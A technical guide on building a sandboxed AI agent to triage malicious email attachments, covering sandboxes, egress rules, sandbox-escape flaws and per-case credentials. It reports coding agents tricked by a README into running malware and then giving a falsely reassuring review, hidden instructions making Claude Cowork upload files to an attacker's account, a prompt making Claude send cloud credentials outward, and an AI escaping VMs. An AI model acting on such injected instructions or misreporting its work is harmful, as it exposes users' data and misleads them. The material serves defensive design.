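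Milanov and Khlaaf report repeated successes but no success rate, so their results cannot show which model or product resists the attack better. Their attack also ends once the program runs. They did not try to escape from a sandbox or gain further privileges, although they argue that a real attacker could.

It is unclear how well Codex's sandbox contained the program. The Hacker News reports that the command ran directly on the host without a sandbox, which fits Claude Code's defaults but not Codex's. However, Codex's sandbox can fail to start inside a container, and the researchers installed the agents on "a Linux system or container", so the Codex test may have run with or without the sandbox.

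In July the attack also needed a user to turn on an autonomous mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that this mode became generally available two days after Friendly Fire appeared. It became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August, and interactive sessions on every plan now start in it, so someone who opens a downloaded library in Claude Code today is already in the mode the attack required. Anthropic has also changed the models and the classifier since July, so a repeat of the experiment could turn out differently.

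### The dispute over what follows

AI Now Institute researchers conclude from the attack that an agent should not take in untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. Taken literally, this rules out the mail agent in any form, because its purpose is to inform a security decision about a stranger's file.

The argument is that each of the usual remedies fails. Better models will not help, because models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Sandboxes have flaws, including two that researchers found this year in Claude Code's sandbox, and code running inside one can try to escape. Human approval fails because people tire of repeated requests and start to trust the agent, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using one.

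Critics of this conclusion mostly accept the point about models. Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that training cannot remove the weakness. Mahammadli blames an arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to protect it. The remedy would be to separate those powers and add controls that do not depend on the model's judgement.

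Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a direct reply to Friendly Fire. Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which does not discuss Friendly Fire but reports an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. This result supports auto mode over manual approval, but it also supports AI Now's low opinion of human oversight.

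Anthropic also commissioned an injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. With all of Claude Code's permission checks off, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%, so the models' own resistance explains more of the result than the classifier does. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft, fraud and phishing, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a different problem, such as a believable README that recommends a harmful program.

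The disagreement is about whether an imperfect barrier is worth having. AI Now is right that a sandbox can fail, but Friendly Fire did not try to break out of one. Analysts accept that risk whenever they detonate a sample, as the mail agent will with the false invoice. It matters that the agent detonates the invoice on a disposable machine with nothing to steal. Friendly Fire is dangerous because the program ran where the agent and its user worked.

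AI Now's objection is harder to answer when it is applied to the agent's verdicts. The agents in Friendly Fire ran the malicious program and also failed to report it. A perfect sandbox would have protected the machine, but the user would still have received a reassuring review of an infected library.

### Which defaults would have limited the attack

Vaughan argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's defaults would have blocked most of the attack. OpenAI's documentation supports two of the defences Vaughan lists. With the network off, the malicious program could not have sent out stolen data or fetched more code, and the sandbox would have stopped it from writing outside the project and temporary folders.

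Vaughan seems mistaken about a third defence, a default policy called "suggest" under which Codex shows the user each command before running it. OpenAI's documentation has no policy of that name. The recommended setting for a version-controlled folder lets Codex run commands there automatically, so the script would probably have run without Codex asking the user, though inside the sandbox. A user who wants to see each command has to choose read-only mode or the stricter "untrusted" approval policy.

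Vaughan also proposes a hook that rejects any command to run a script from the project under review. The hook is a tool mediator, so text in a README cannot change its decision. But the sample code checks for only four common script extensions, and in some of AI Now's runs the model skipped the script and launched the malicious program directly. The hook would have allowed this because the program's name has none of those extensions. Listing the few commands that the agent may run is safer than trying to describe every dangerous one.

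None of Claude Code's default settings would have contained the program once auto mode had approved it. Manual mode, still the usual starting point in July, would have shown the command to a person, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives little reason to think most people would have refused it.

### Criteria for choosing

These questions should decide the choice of framework for an agent that reads hostile files:

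- Can the designer leave out the shell? The mail agent needs to look up a hash, unpack an archive, extract strings, decompile code, request a detonation and submit a verdict. If those are its only tools, it cannot follow a README's advice to run a script on its own machine.
- Does the framework load instructions or settings from the folder it examines? For hostile samples it should load none.
- What happens when a safeguard fails? Claude Code refuses an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it and returns no verdict, which is the right response. Running commands without a sandbox because the sandbox failed to start is the wrong one.
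- Can staff reconstruct a verdict afterwards? A transcript records what the agent did. Project Ire's chain of evidence comes closer to recording why it reached its conclusion.
- Has anyone measured the agent on similar files? Project Ire's recall of 0.83 on drivers would have been a poor guide to its 0.26 on the harder files.
- How often do the defaults change? Claude Code's changed several times in 2026, so a company that relies on it should fix the version and check the settings again before each update.

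For triaging the thousand daily attachments, these criteria favour a small purpose-built agent with only the six tools above, perhaps assembled from a library such as Microsoft Agent Framework. It would be less flexible than a general-purpose coding agent, but triage repeats the same few steps and needs little flexibility. A coding agent makes more sense for the handful of files that a human analyst wants to explore in depth, because nobody can list in advance every tool that work will need.

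### Settings to change first

A team that does use Claude Code for this work should begin with the machine it runs on. Anthropic advises that the shell sandbox is not sufficient on its own for unattended work, and that a virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. The remaining changes take a few minutes:

- Start Claude Code in an empty folder and keep samples elsewhere, so that it does not treat the sample as its trusted project.
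- Use the "dontAsk" mode with a short list of permitted tools. Claude Code then refuses every call that would otherwise have needed approval.
- Disable auto mode in the settings that administrators control.
- Turn on the sandbox, require it to start, and forbid the agent from retrying failed commands outside it. These are three separate settings.

With Codex, the team can keep the default sandbox and leave the network off. Read-only mode with approval requests disabled further limits the agent to reading files, so any detonation has to happen through a separate tool on another machine. The team should keep auto-review off for samples.

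The team should also turn on Codex's log export. With the network off, a local agent cannot send the logs, so the team has to either allow a connection to its own log server or collect the transcripts from disk.

Some users turn off the Codex sandbox because they already run it in a container. OpenAI recommends this only for trusted code. Code in a malicious project could steal anything accessible from the container, including the credentials Codex uses.

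## Building the sandbox and the analysis lab

A container gives little protection when the agent, its credentials and the sample are all inside it. Before choosing a type of sandbox, the designer of the mail agent has to decide which machines will run the model, the agent loop, the static tools and the sample, and which of them may connect to each other.

### Where each part runs

*Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux* (Zeltser, 2026) notes that the model usually runs on its provider's servers because few analysts host a capable one themselves. Everything the agent reads is then sent to the provider. Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* stresses that samples never leave REMnux, only text such as strings and tool output. This is less reassuring for documents than for programs, because if an attachment turns out to be a real contract, its text is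 the confidential part.

REMnux's documentation advises against default or free models that might train on users' data. OpenCode, the AI assistant installed on REMnux, comes with a default model, so a team should replace it before the first real case. A local model would keep the text it processes in the lab and remove the need for an outside connection.

Zeltser's September 2026 tips recommend running the agent loop in the lab in case of prompt injection. It most often runs on REMnux itself, next to the tools. Zeltser's lab design also shows it on the analyst's workstation, as a higher-risk alternative. According to REMnux's documentation, one advantage of using the workstation is that the REMnux machine then needs no internet access, whereas an agent inside REMnux needs a route to its provider. Running the mail agent in its own small virtual machine (VM) inside the lab keeps the tools offline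 and keeps the analyst's files off the machine that a hijacked agent would be running on.

The static tools, which run on REMnux, also need a sandbox because a flaw in an unpacker or decompiler can let a malformed file take control. The REMnux MCP server connects the agent to more than 200 of these tools. Zeltser reports in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* that one standard request runs about 16 of them on a Windows program. When the combined output exceeds about 32 KB, the server sends the agent a summary and saves the rest to files.

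Some of the server's features suit a human analyst better than an unattended agent. One of its tools can run any command, so the mail agent should not have it. According to Portland State University's *AI-Assisted Security Analysis*, the server by default lets each command run for up to 300 seconds and leaves off the option that restricts the agent to the sample and output folders. The designer should turn that option on.

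The sample detonates on another machine, and the agent only needs to request the run and read the results. CAPE Sandbox, a detonation system, has an MCP server that lets an agent fetch Windows event logs, memory dumps and recorded web traffic. The server can also download samples and list the available routes to the internet. An agent doing triage needs neither tool, so the designer can leave both out.

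The agent's VM should be able to open connections to the tools and the detonation system, but neither should be able to open any to the agent's VM. Results come back as replies to the agent's requests. This protects the agent's machine, but the replies still contain text written by the sample's author, which can sway the agent's verdict on the sample.

### Why the agent and the sample need separate machines

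If the agent detonated the false invoice on its own machine, the program could look for the provider key, as the Shai-Hulud worm does. It could also send data over the agent's route to the provider, because a simple firewall rule that opens the route for one program opens it for all programs on the machine. It could edit the logs before the agent read them, or replace an analysis tool with one that reports every file as clean. Restoring the machine to a clean state would erase the agent's work on the case along with the malware.

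Zeltser's lab runs Windows samples in a separate VM, but Zeltser suggests that analysts might run other samples on REMnux, where the agent usually runs too. A lab that expects Linux malware therefore needs a second Linux VM for detonation.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a more mundane reason for the separation. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, originally ran the whole agent inside a VM, so the product was unusable if the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside, so the agent can still respond and help diagnose the fault. In the mail lab, if a sample crashed its VM, the lab would lose that one result but the queue would keep running.

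After Anthropic moved the loop inside the VM, a process outside the VM no longer had the authority to grant an exception to the sandbox. Anthropic considers the security impact minimal, because the VM still limits the files and addresses that the agent's code can reach. The same reasoning applies to the mail agent only if the agent cannot run commands on its own VM.

### Containers, gVisor, Firecracker and full virtual machines

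A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine. All the containers on a host share that kernel, so a single exploitable flaw in it can be enough to let malware escape.

gVisor adds a kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most of the code's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. An attacker would usually need to break gVisor first and then find a second flaw beneath it.

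Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a micro-virtual machine, which has its own Linux kernel and only a few simulated devices. A full virtual machine also has its own kernel but simulates a more complete computer, with graphics, disks and USB ports. A full virtual machine can run Windows, but its extra devices give an attacker more code to probe for flaws.

| Type | What an escape usually requires | Typical start-up | Cost | Use in the mail lab |
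|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | One flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting | Under a second | Little beyond the tools' own needs | Static tools, inside a VM |
| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor and another in the host's defences | About a second | Slower file access and system calls | Static tools that run correctly under it |
| Firecracker | A flaw in Firecracker or the host's virtualisation layer | About an eighth of a second for a minimal Linux system | A few megabytes, plus the memory that the guest uses | Linux samples |
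| Full VM | A flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs VMs) or its simulated devices | Tens of seconds to boot Windows, less from a saved state | Several gigabytes of memory | Windows samples |

Start-up time rarely determines which sandbox to use, because decompiling or detonating a file can take minutes. The file's target operating system matters more, because containers on a Linux host, gVisor and Firecracker all run Linux software. If the false invoice is a Windows program, as most mailed malware is, it needs a full VM.

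Full VMs are affordable at this scale. According to REMnux's installation guide, 4 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk are enough for most people. Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Claude set up a Windows sandbox in Microsoft's Azure cloud, detonate live malware there and test eight detection rules. The cloud resources cost about $0.36 in total, not counting the AI subscription. At that price per attachment, detonating all 1,000 would cost $360 a day, and a hash lookup should already have settled many of them. Botelho's results also show why detonation is worth paying for. Claude had written the eight rules from static analysis alone, and four failed to detect the malware when it first ran.

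Even a full VM can be escaped. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an AI model built for security work escaped from a VM three times when asked to try. The physical machine that runs the detonation VMs should therefore hold nothing valuable and do no other work.

### Connecting the agent but not the malware

The agent has to reach its model provider, but the sample should reach nothing, or only a simulated internet. MITRE D3FEND's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* lists rules that block all outgoing traffic by default, then limit which hosts a machine may contact, which protocols it may use and what the traffic may contain. A firewall can enforce these rules on the machine itself or on the network link.

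Zeltser's tips suggest using restrict-egress, a script from the REMnux project, to limit the agent's connection to the addresses it needs. This is a good start for an analyst who supervises the work. But the REMnux project publishes the default password for its VM, so malicious code running there could use it to become administrator and delete the rules. An unattended lab should also enforce the rules on a gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing traffic must pass through.

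REMnux also offers single tools as containers, and these can make outgoing connections by default. The designer has to switch their network off explicitly.

A mistake in a firewall rule is easy to miss, because the agent works just as well when the rule blocks nothing. To guard against this, a firewall script reproduced by CodeFactor sets the rules, then tries to contact a forbidden site and stops with an error if the connection succeeds. It then checks that an allowed site still responds.

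The detonation VM needs a different arrangement because much malware does little until it can contact a server. REMnux can imitate the network services that a sample expects. A host-only network usually joins the two VMs and also connects them to the physical host, but not to the internet. The host then depends on its own firewall for protection from the sample. An internal network connects only the VMs, so TCM Security's *Host-only Safety & Internal Networks* recommends it as an extra level of safety. The mail lab should use an internal network because it runs hostile code all day without supervision.

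A simulated internet also stops the attacker's server from sending text to the agent through the detonation log. But the lab never receives the program a real server would have supplied. If the false invoice only tries to download something and then exits, the agent does not have enough evidence to call it benign.

Restricting the agent can also keep it from finishing an analysis. Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes a case in which standard tools could not open an obscure archive format. The agent looked up the format's documentation on the web, wrote a parser and extracted the file list. The mail agent could not have done this, so it would have to return "undecided" and leave the file to an analyst, who can download the documentation and bring it into the lab.

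### How an allowed address can carry data out

Claude Cowork's firewall allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The firewall allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

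Anthropic concluded that allowing access to an address means allowing access to every function available there. A model provider's address may offer file storage as well as model responses. GitHub, which the script on CodeFactor allows, lets anyone open an account and receive uploads.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that blocks any request to its servers without the VM's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer.

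Firewall rules can also restrict more than addresses. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?*, its NemoClaw software can limit each rule to a particular program, type of request and path on the server. The mail lab could use such a rule to allow questions to the model but block file uploads. The lab would still need the token check, because an attacker's key might also work for ordinary questions, and the attacker might be able to read them in the account's records.

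A program can also leak data through DNS by hiding it in the names it looks up. These queries may reach a server the attacker controls even if the firewall blocks all other traffic. In the mail lab, the gateway should handle all DNS look-ups and refuse any name that is not on its allowlist.

### Snapshots and earlier reports

Zeltser advises analysts to take a snapshot of each machine in its clean state. In an automated lab, software should restore that snapshot after every detonation. Otherwise, malware from one attachment could still be running when the next one arrives, and the agent might attribute the malware's behaviour to a harmless file.

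Zeltser also recommends hiding earlier reports and other leftovers of analysis from the agent, because it may reuse their conclusions. These files are easy to leave exposed on REMnux because tools save their output to a shared folder by default, and that folder is one of the two that the path restriction leaves open. Using a fresh copy of the tools machine for each attachment keeps earlier reports away from the agent. Anything it then finds that looks like an analyst's report must have come from the sample.

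Zeltser advises analysts who work interactively to have the agent ask before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs a sample. If the agent processes 1,000 attachments a day, nobody could answer all those requests. Most of them become unnecessary if the lab gives the agent no way to upload or install anything and lets it run a sample only by sending it to the detonation system.

### How sandboxes fail

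Two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox show what can go wrong when part of an agent runs outside the sandbox. Both are listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a flaw in how Claude Code handled symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. Code inside the sandbox could create a link that pointed outside the project folder. When the unsandboxed part of Claude Code later wrote to that path, it followed the link and wrote outside the folder without asking the user. Neither the sandboxed code nor the unsandboxed part could have done this alone. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. Its general remedy for such faults is to work out where a link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

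*CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (NVD, 2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code protected a settings file. If the file did not exist when the program started, code in the sandbox could create it and add commands, which Claude Code ran with the user's full privileges at the next restart. Version 2.1.2 fixed this. Making the whole settings folder read-only is safer, because the protection then does not depend on which files exist.

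Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found the same pattern across the industry. They work for Pillar Security and tested the coding agents Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox. It wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it. They sort the faults into four classes:

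- Some sandboxes allow everything except a list of dangerous operations, and the list is never complete. The remedy is to forbid everything and list what the agent needs.
- Many project settings are really code, as the Shai-Hulud attacks showed. The remedy is to protect those files and to run the tools under the same limits as the agent.
- Some products approve a command by its name. Codex treated one command as read-only without checking options that changed what it did. The remedy is to check the whole command and its possible side effects.
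- Background services on the host can act for the agent with greater privileges. Docker, which manages containers, was reachable from three of the products. The remedy is to block access to such services unless the task requires them.

Pillar Security sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it has an interest in presenting them as a serious problem. The vendors' responses mostly support its findings. Cursor's developers fixed the flaws Pillar reported, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity bug in Codex. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity but lowered their rating because it considered the flaws hard to exploit.

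The agent's machine in the mail lab has no code editor, but other programs will read the sandbox's output. The ticket system displays the agent's report, a collector reads the logs, and an analyst may open the output folder on a workstation. The lab should therefore export results as plain text in fixed fields, and analysts should open anything else inside the lab.

Docker needs the same caution, because the REMnux server can control its tools through Docker, and whoever controls Docker can usually control the machine it runs on. The designer should keep Docker on the tools VM and let the agent connect to the server over the network with an access token.

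### What model-level protection cannot do

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its main products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a sandbox built from the operating system's controls, and this sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Cowork runs code in a full VM because its typical user cannot judge whether a shell command is safe.

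According to Anthropic, training and classifiers influence what a model tends to do, but only the environment limits what it can do. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

Such defences failed in a test inside Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack. Friendly Fire's README succeeded for a similar reason, since its advice fitted the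 user's request.

Anthropic also warns designers about software they write themselves. In its products, the hypervisors and gVisor held, but the custom proxy in Cowork failed. The advice is good but hard to follow completely, since Anthropic fixed that failure with another custom proxy. Designers can at least keep such components small and test them more thoroughly than the rest.

Anthropic's business customers found that the strong isolation of Cowork's VM prevented their security tools from monitoring activity inside it, a side effect Anthropic had not planned for. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but this does not provide live monitoring. The mail lab will have the same problem unless the gateway and the hypervisor keep their own records.

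### A lab for the mail agent

The plan uses three kinds of VM and a gateway. A small VM runs the agent loop and holds no samples. A second VM runs the REMnux server, which starts a new container without a network for each attachment. Windows VMs on a separate physical machine detonate the samples, next to a machine that simulates the internet. Keys for the provider and the company's systems stay on the gateway, outside every sandbox.

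An intake service with no model in it copies each attachment from the mail system into the lab. The agent refers to each file by a case number and never handles the file itself.

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Intake service | Tools VM and detonation system | One attachment per case |
| Agent's VM | Gateway | Questions to the model, hash lookups and the finished verdict |
| Agent's VM | Tools VM | Requests for the permitted tools, with text in reply |
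| Agent's VM | Detonation system | A case number to run, with a report in reply |
| Detonation VM | Simulated internet | Anything |
| Detonation VM | Its controller | A record of the run, which the controller treats as hostile |

The firewall refuses every other connection.

The hash lookup and the static tools don't show whether the false invoice is malicious, so the agent sends the case number to the detonation system. There, the program tries to contact its owner, and the simulated internet responds. The agent reads the record of this activity and submits its verdict through the gateway. The lab then deletes the container and restores the Windows VM.

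If 300 of the 1,000 attachments need detonation and each run takes five minutes including the reset, the lab needs 25 hours of machine time a day. Two Windows VMs could handle that if mail arrived evenly around the clock. If it all arrived during an eight-hour working day, the lab would need at least four to keep up.

### Checklist for judging a lab

- Does the sample ever run on the machine that holds the agent loop? It should not, whichever operating system the sample was written for.
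- What can the detonation VM reach? A test program there should fail to contact the provider, the company network and any public address.
- Where are the firewall rules? Code with full control of the agent's VM should still be unable to change them.
- What can someone do at each allowed address? If it accepts uploads, the gateway should check whose account they go to.
- Which programs outside the sandbox read files that the agent or sample can write? None of them should run or load those files.
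- Can the agent reach Docker or another privileged service? Triage gives it no reason to.
- Does every attachment start from a clean copy, without reports from earlier cases?
- Does the queue stop if the sandbox or firewall fails to start?
- Who installs security updates for the hypervisor and the agent framework, and how quickly? Both of the Claude Code flaws had fixes, but someone who updates by hand has to install them.

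## Giving the agent an identity and credentials

The lab's firewall limits which machines the mail agent can contact, but the gateway still passes every request the agent has permission to make. The damage from a hijack therefore also depends on whose permissions the agent uses.

### The rights an agent inherits

Claude Code and Codex run under the user's account, so their commands have the same permissions as the user's. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment*, documentation from a company that sells access-control software, warns that an agent on a workstation can read any credentials available there and do anything the user can, in the user's name. Those credentials usually include tokens, which services accept in place of a password once someone has logged in.

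Inherited rights are especially dangerous when the user is a security analyst. Analysts can often search every mailbox in the company, release quarantined mail and run commands on employees' laptops. They can also open case files, which may hold evidence against colleagues or details of unfixed weaknesses. If an analyst started the mail agent from an ordinary workstation session and the false invoice hijacked it, the invoice's sender would gain all of the analyst's access, and the logs would attribute the sender's actions to the analyst.

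In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) describes how Anthropic assigns identities to its own agents. Some agents have a service account, which belongs to no person and serves a single purpose. Others use the credentials of an employee who sits at the keyboard and answers for what the agent does. Accountability becomes unclear between these cases, when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. A mail agent that runs all day on an analyst's login would have this problem. Clinton gives ticket triage as a typical job for a service account, and attachment triage is similar work.

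### One identity per agent, one token per case

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose treating an agent like any other program that needs access to services, and reusing the standards that already exist for such programs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a vendor's guide for security managers, recommends a similar arrangement. In the mail lab it would work like this:

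1. The agent receives one permanent identifier and a short-lived certificate that proves the identifier belongs to it. Before issuing the certificate, the identity system can check that the machine runs the expected software.
2. When an attachment arrives, the intake service opens a case. An authorisation server, which decides who may access what, issues a task token for that case and ties it to the agent.
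3. The agent's framework exchanges the task token for narrower tokens, each valid for one service and a few actions.
4. When the case closes, the server revokes the tokens. Any that it misses expire soon afterwards.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The arrangement above avoids the choice by giving the agent a fixed identifier, so staff can follow it across months of cases, and rights that last for a single case.

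Many services still expect an API key, a fixed password for programs. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and the key doesn't identify the agent. Static keys also tend to stay valid for a long time because replacing them is troublesome.

### What the token records

The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. An OAuth token is often a short signed record with these fields:

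- the client: the agent that makes the request
- the subject: the person or system the agent acts for
- the audience: the service that should accept the token
- the scope: the permitted actions
- the expiry time

An audience-bound token names its intended service, and every other service rejects it. Suppose an attacker uses a malformed attachment to take over the tools server, which routinely handles hostile files. The attacker could copy the token that the agent presented there, but the ticket system would refuse it because the token's audience field names the tools server. This works only if each service checks the field. A tool that needs another service should therefore exchange the token it received for a new one rather than forward it.

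A thief could still use the stolen token on the tools server until it expired. Some systems therefore require the caller to sign each request with a private key, so that the token is useless alone. This stops a thief elsewhere on the network, but not a hijacked agent, because the agent's framework holds the key and signs its requests.

The client and subject fields together record the delegation, and Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider both when they decide on a request. If an analyst asks the mail agent to re-examine an old case, the service can refuse when either the analyst or the agent has no right to open it, so the agent doesn't gain access by working for someone with broader rights.

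For most attachments there is no such analyst because the mail filter starts the case, so the subject is the intake service. Teleport recommends linking every agent to the human who started it, which is hard to apply to a queue that runs continuously. A reasonable substitute is to name one employee as the agent's owner and record that name with the agent's identity.

An analyst may also want the agent to do something its token doesn't allow, such as opening a related case. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to issue a new grant for this, and don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation. A hijacked agent could fake the click, but it couldn't fake the grant. The server can ask the analyst for approval directly, through a notification on their phone.

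### Revocation when the case closes

OpenAI's guide treats stopping a task and revoking its authority as separate operations. A token that the agent has already passed to another service may still work after staff kill the agent's process, and work already under way continues if they only revoke the token. The lab's software should do both whenever a case closes, even if it ends in a crash or a refusal.

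How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. A service can verify a signed token by itself, which is fast, but it will accept a revoked token until it expires unless someone notifies the service. It can instead check each token with the authorisation server, which adds a network request but detects a revocation immediately. The mail lab can use the slower check for verdicts, where a mistake delivers malware, and rely on short expiry times for the static tools.

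Credential expiry matters because people are slow to notice misuse. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A token that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices the misuse.

### How a broker attaches the secret

Short-lived tokens cover the lab's own services, but the model provider and the threat-intelligence service may still require a long-lived key. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make it reveal them. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, sets the stricter goal of keeping credentials out of the agent's whole runtime.

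A credential broker can achieve both. In the mail lab, it runs on the gateway, outside the sandbox. To look up a file, the agent's framework sends the broker a request that contains its case token but not the threat-intelligence key. The broker checks the token, adds the key, forwards the request and returns only the answer. Anthropic uses the same method in the remote version of Claude Cowork. According to Clinton, a proxy adds the tokens for connected services after the request has left the sandbox.

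A hijacked agent can still misuse the broker in several ways:

- If the agent writes the full web request, it can name the attacker's server as the destination, and a careless broker will send the key there. McKerchar's remedy is a sealed tool: the agent picks an operation and fills in a few values, while the broker fixes the address and everything else.
- The agent can use any permitted operation for a bad purpose without ever seeing the key.
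- It can hide data in the values it fills in. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so a false "hash" could carry 32 bytes of a confidential contract to an outside service with each look-up. The broker can prevent this by taking the hash from the intake service's record of the case.

A team has to define each sealed tool in advance and will probably have to build part of the pattern itself, because McKerchar found no single project that provides all of it. The mail agent has only six tools, which keeps that work small.

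### SHADI and Teleport as examples

SHADI is software for running agents securely on a single computer. AGNTCY's *Architecture*, the project's own documentation, explains how it ties an agent's identity to a person's:

seed = HKDF-SHA256(person's key material, fixed salt, agent's name)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one secret from another. SHADI turns the resulting 32-byte seed into the agent's key pair and identifier. The same inputs always give the same seed, so SHADI can recompute the key later and detect a substitute. But anyone who steals the person's key material can recreate the keys of all their agents, and replacing one agent's key requires changing the agent's name or the source material. It would be unwise to derive an unattended mail agent's key from the key material of an analyst who may leave the company.

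SHADI's handling of secrets is more useful here. Its policies distinguish between letting a process read a secret and letting it start another program that receives the secret. In the second case, SHADI's broker waits until the new program is running, checks its identity and file path, and delivers the secret once, so the agent that started the program never gets it. AGNTCY recommends this second approach for processes driven by a language model, although its demonstration agent for security work appears to fetch its GitHub token directly.

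This delivery method works on macOS and Linux but not yet on Windows, and it does not protect the secret if the operating system is compromised. The program that receives the secret runs on the same computer as the agent. SHADI therefore suits an analyst's workstation better than the mail lab, where the gateway can keep keys on a separate machine.

Teleport's framework covers a company's whole infrastructure. The user, the agent and the environment it runs in each have their own identity, and databases and other services check these identities before they allow an operation. The agent runs in a virtual machine with a time limit. Teleport argues that identity depends on sandboxing, because an agent that can find other credentials on its machine can bypass the checks. That argument holds whichever vendor a team chooses. Beams, the product that implements the framework, runs agents on infrastructure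 that Teleport manages, so a company would have to decide whether to allow its attachments there.

Both descriptions come from the developers and explain a design. Neither reports how the design performed against a hijacked agent.

### Standards in late 2026

No finished standard for agent identity exists yet. NIST published its concept paper in February 2026, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates the launch of a broader programme to 17 February. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separately collected and summarised comments on agent security.

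NIST's identity project is still at an early stage. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as soliciting comments, and NIST has not yet decided whether a demonstration or something else would help most. NIST staff have also started a series of blog posts. In their August post, they argue that many of the problems with agents are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

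In September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, but a designer can apply them to an agent's tokens too.

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft. By September 2026, an IETF working group on program identity had adopted the proposal and replaced the individual draft with its own. Adoption means the group considers the text worth developing, not that the IETF has approved it. According to API Evangelist, none of the group's documents has yet become a published standard.

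OpenAI's guide agrees with the draft on most points, but this is weak evidence that the advice is right, because an OpenAI employee helped write the draft and the guide cites it. The stronger argument for the approach is that its main components, such as OAuth, were widely used before anyone applied them to agents.

### Credentials for the mail agent

The lifetimes below are starting points for the mail lab, not figures from a standard.

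| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent certificate | Proves that a request comes from the mail agent; opens nothing by itself | One hour, with automatic renewal | Agent's VM |
| Case token | Obtains the next three tokens, and look-ups and model questions through the broker | Until the verdict, at most one hour | Agent's VM |
| Tools token | Permitted static tools, on this file only | 15 minutes, renewable while the case is open | Agent's VM |
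| Detonation token | One run of this file, and the report | 15 minutes, renewable while the case is open | Agent's VM |
| Verdict token | One verdict and one ticket for this case | One use | Agent's VM |
| Model provider key | Questions to the model; no file storage | Minutes if the provider supports it, otherwise regular replacement | Gateway |
| Threat-intelligence key | Hash look-ups; no uploads | Regular replacement | Gateway |
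| Mail and ticket credentials | Release or quarantine one message; create one ticket | A few minutes | Gateway |

At four tokens per case, 1,000 attachments a day need 4,000 tokens, or one every 22 seconds, which is a light load for an authorisation server. The agent has no mailbox access because the intake service has already copied the attachment.

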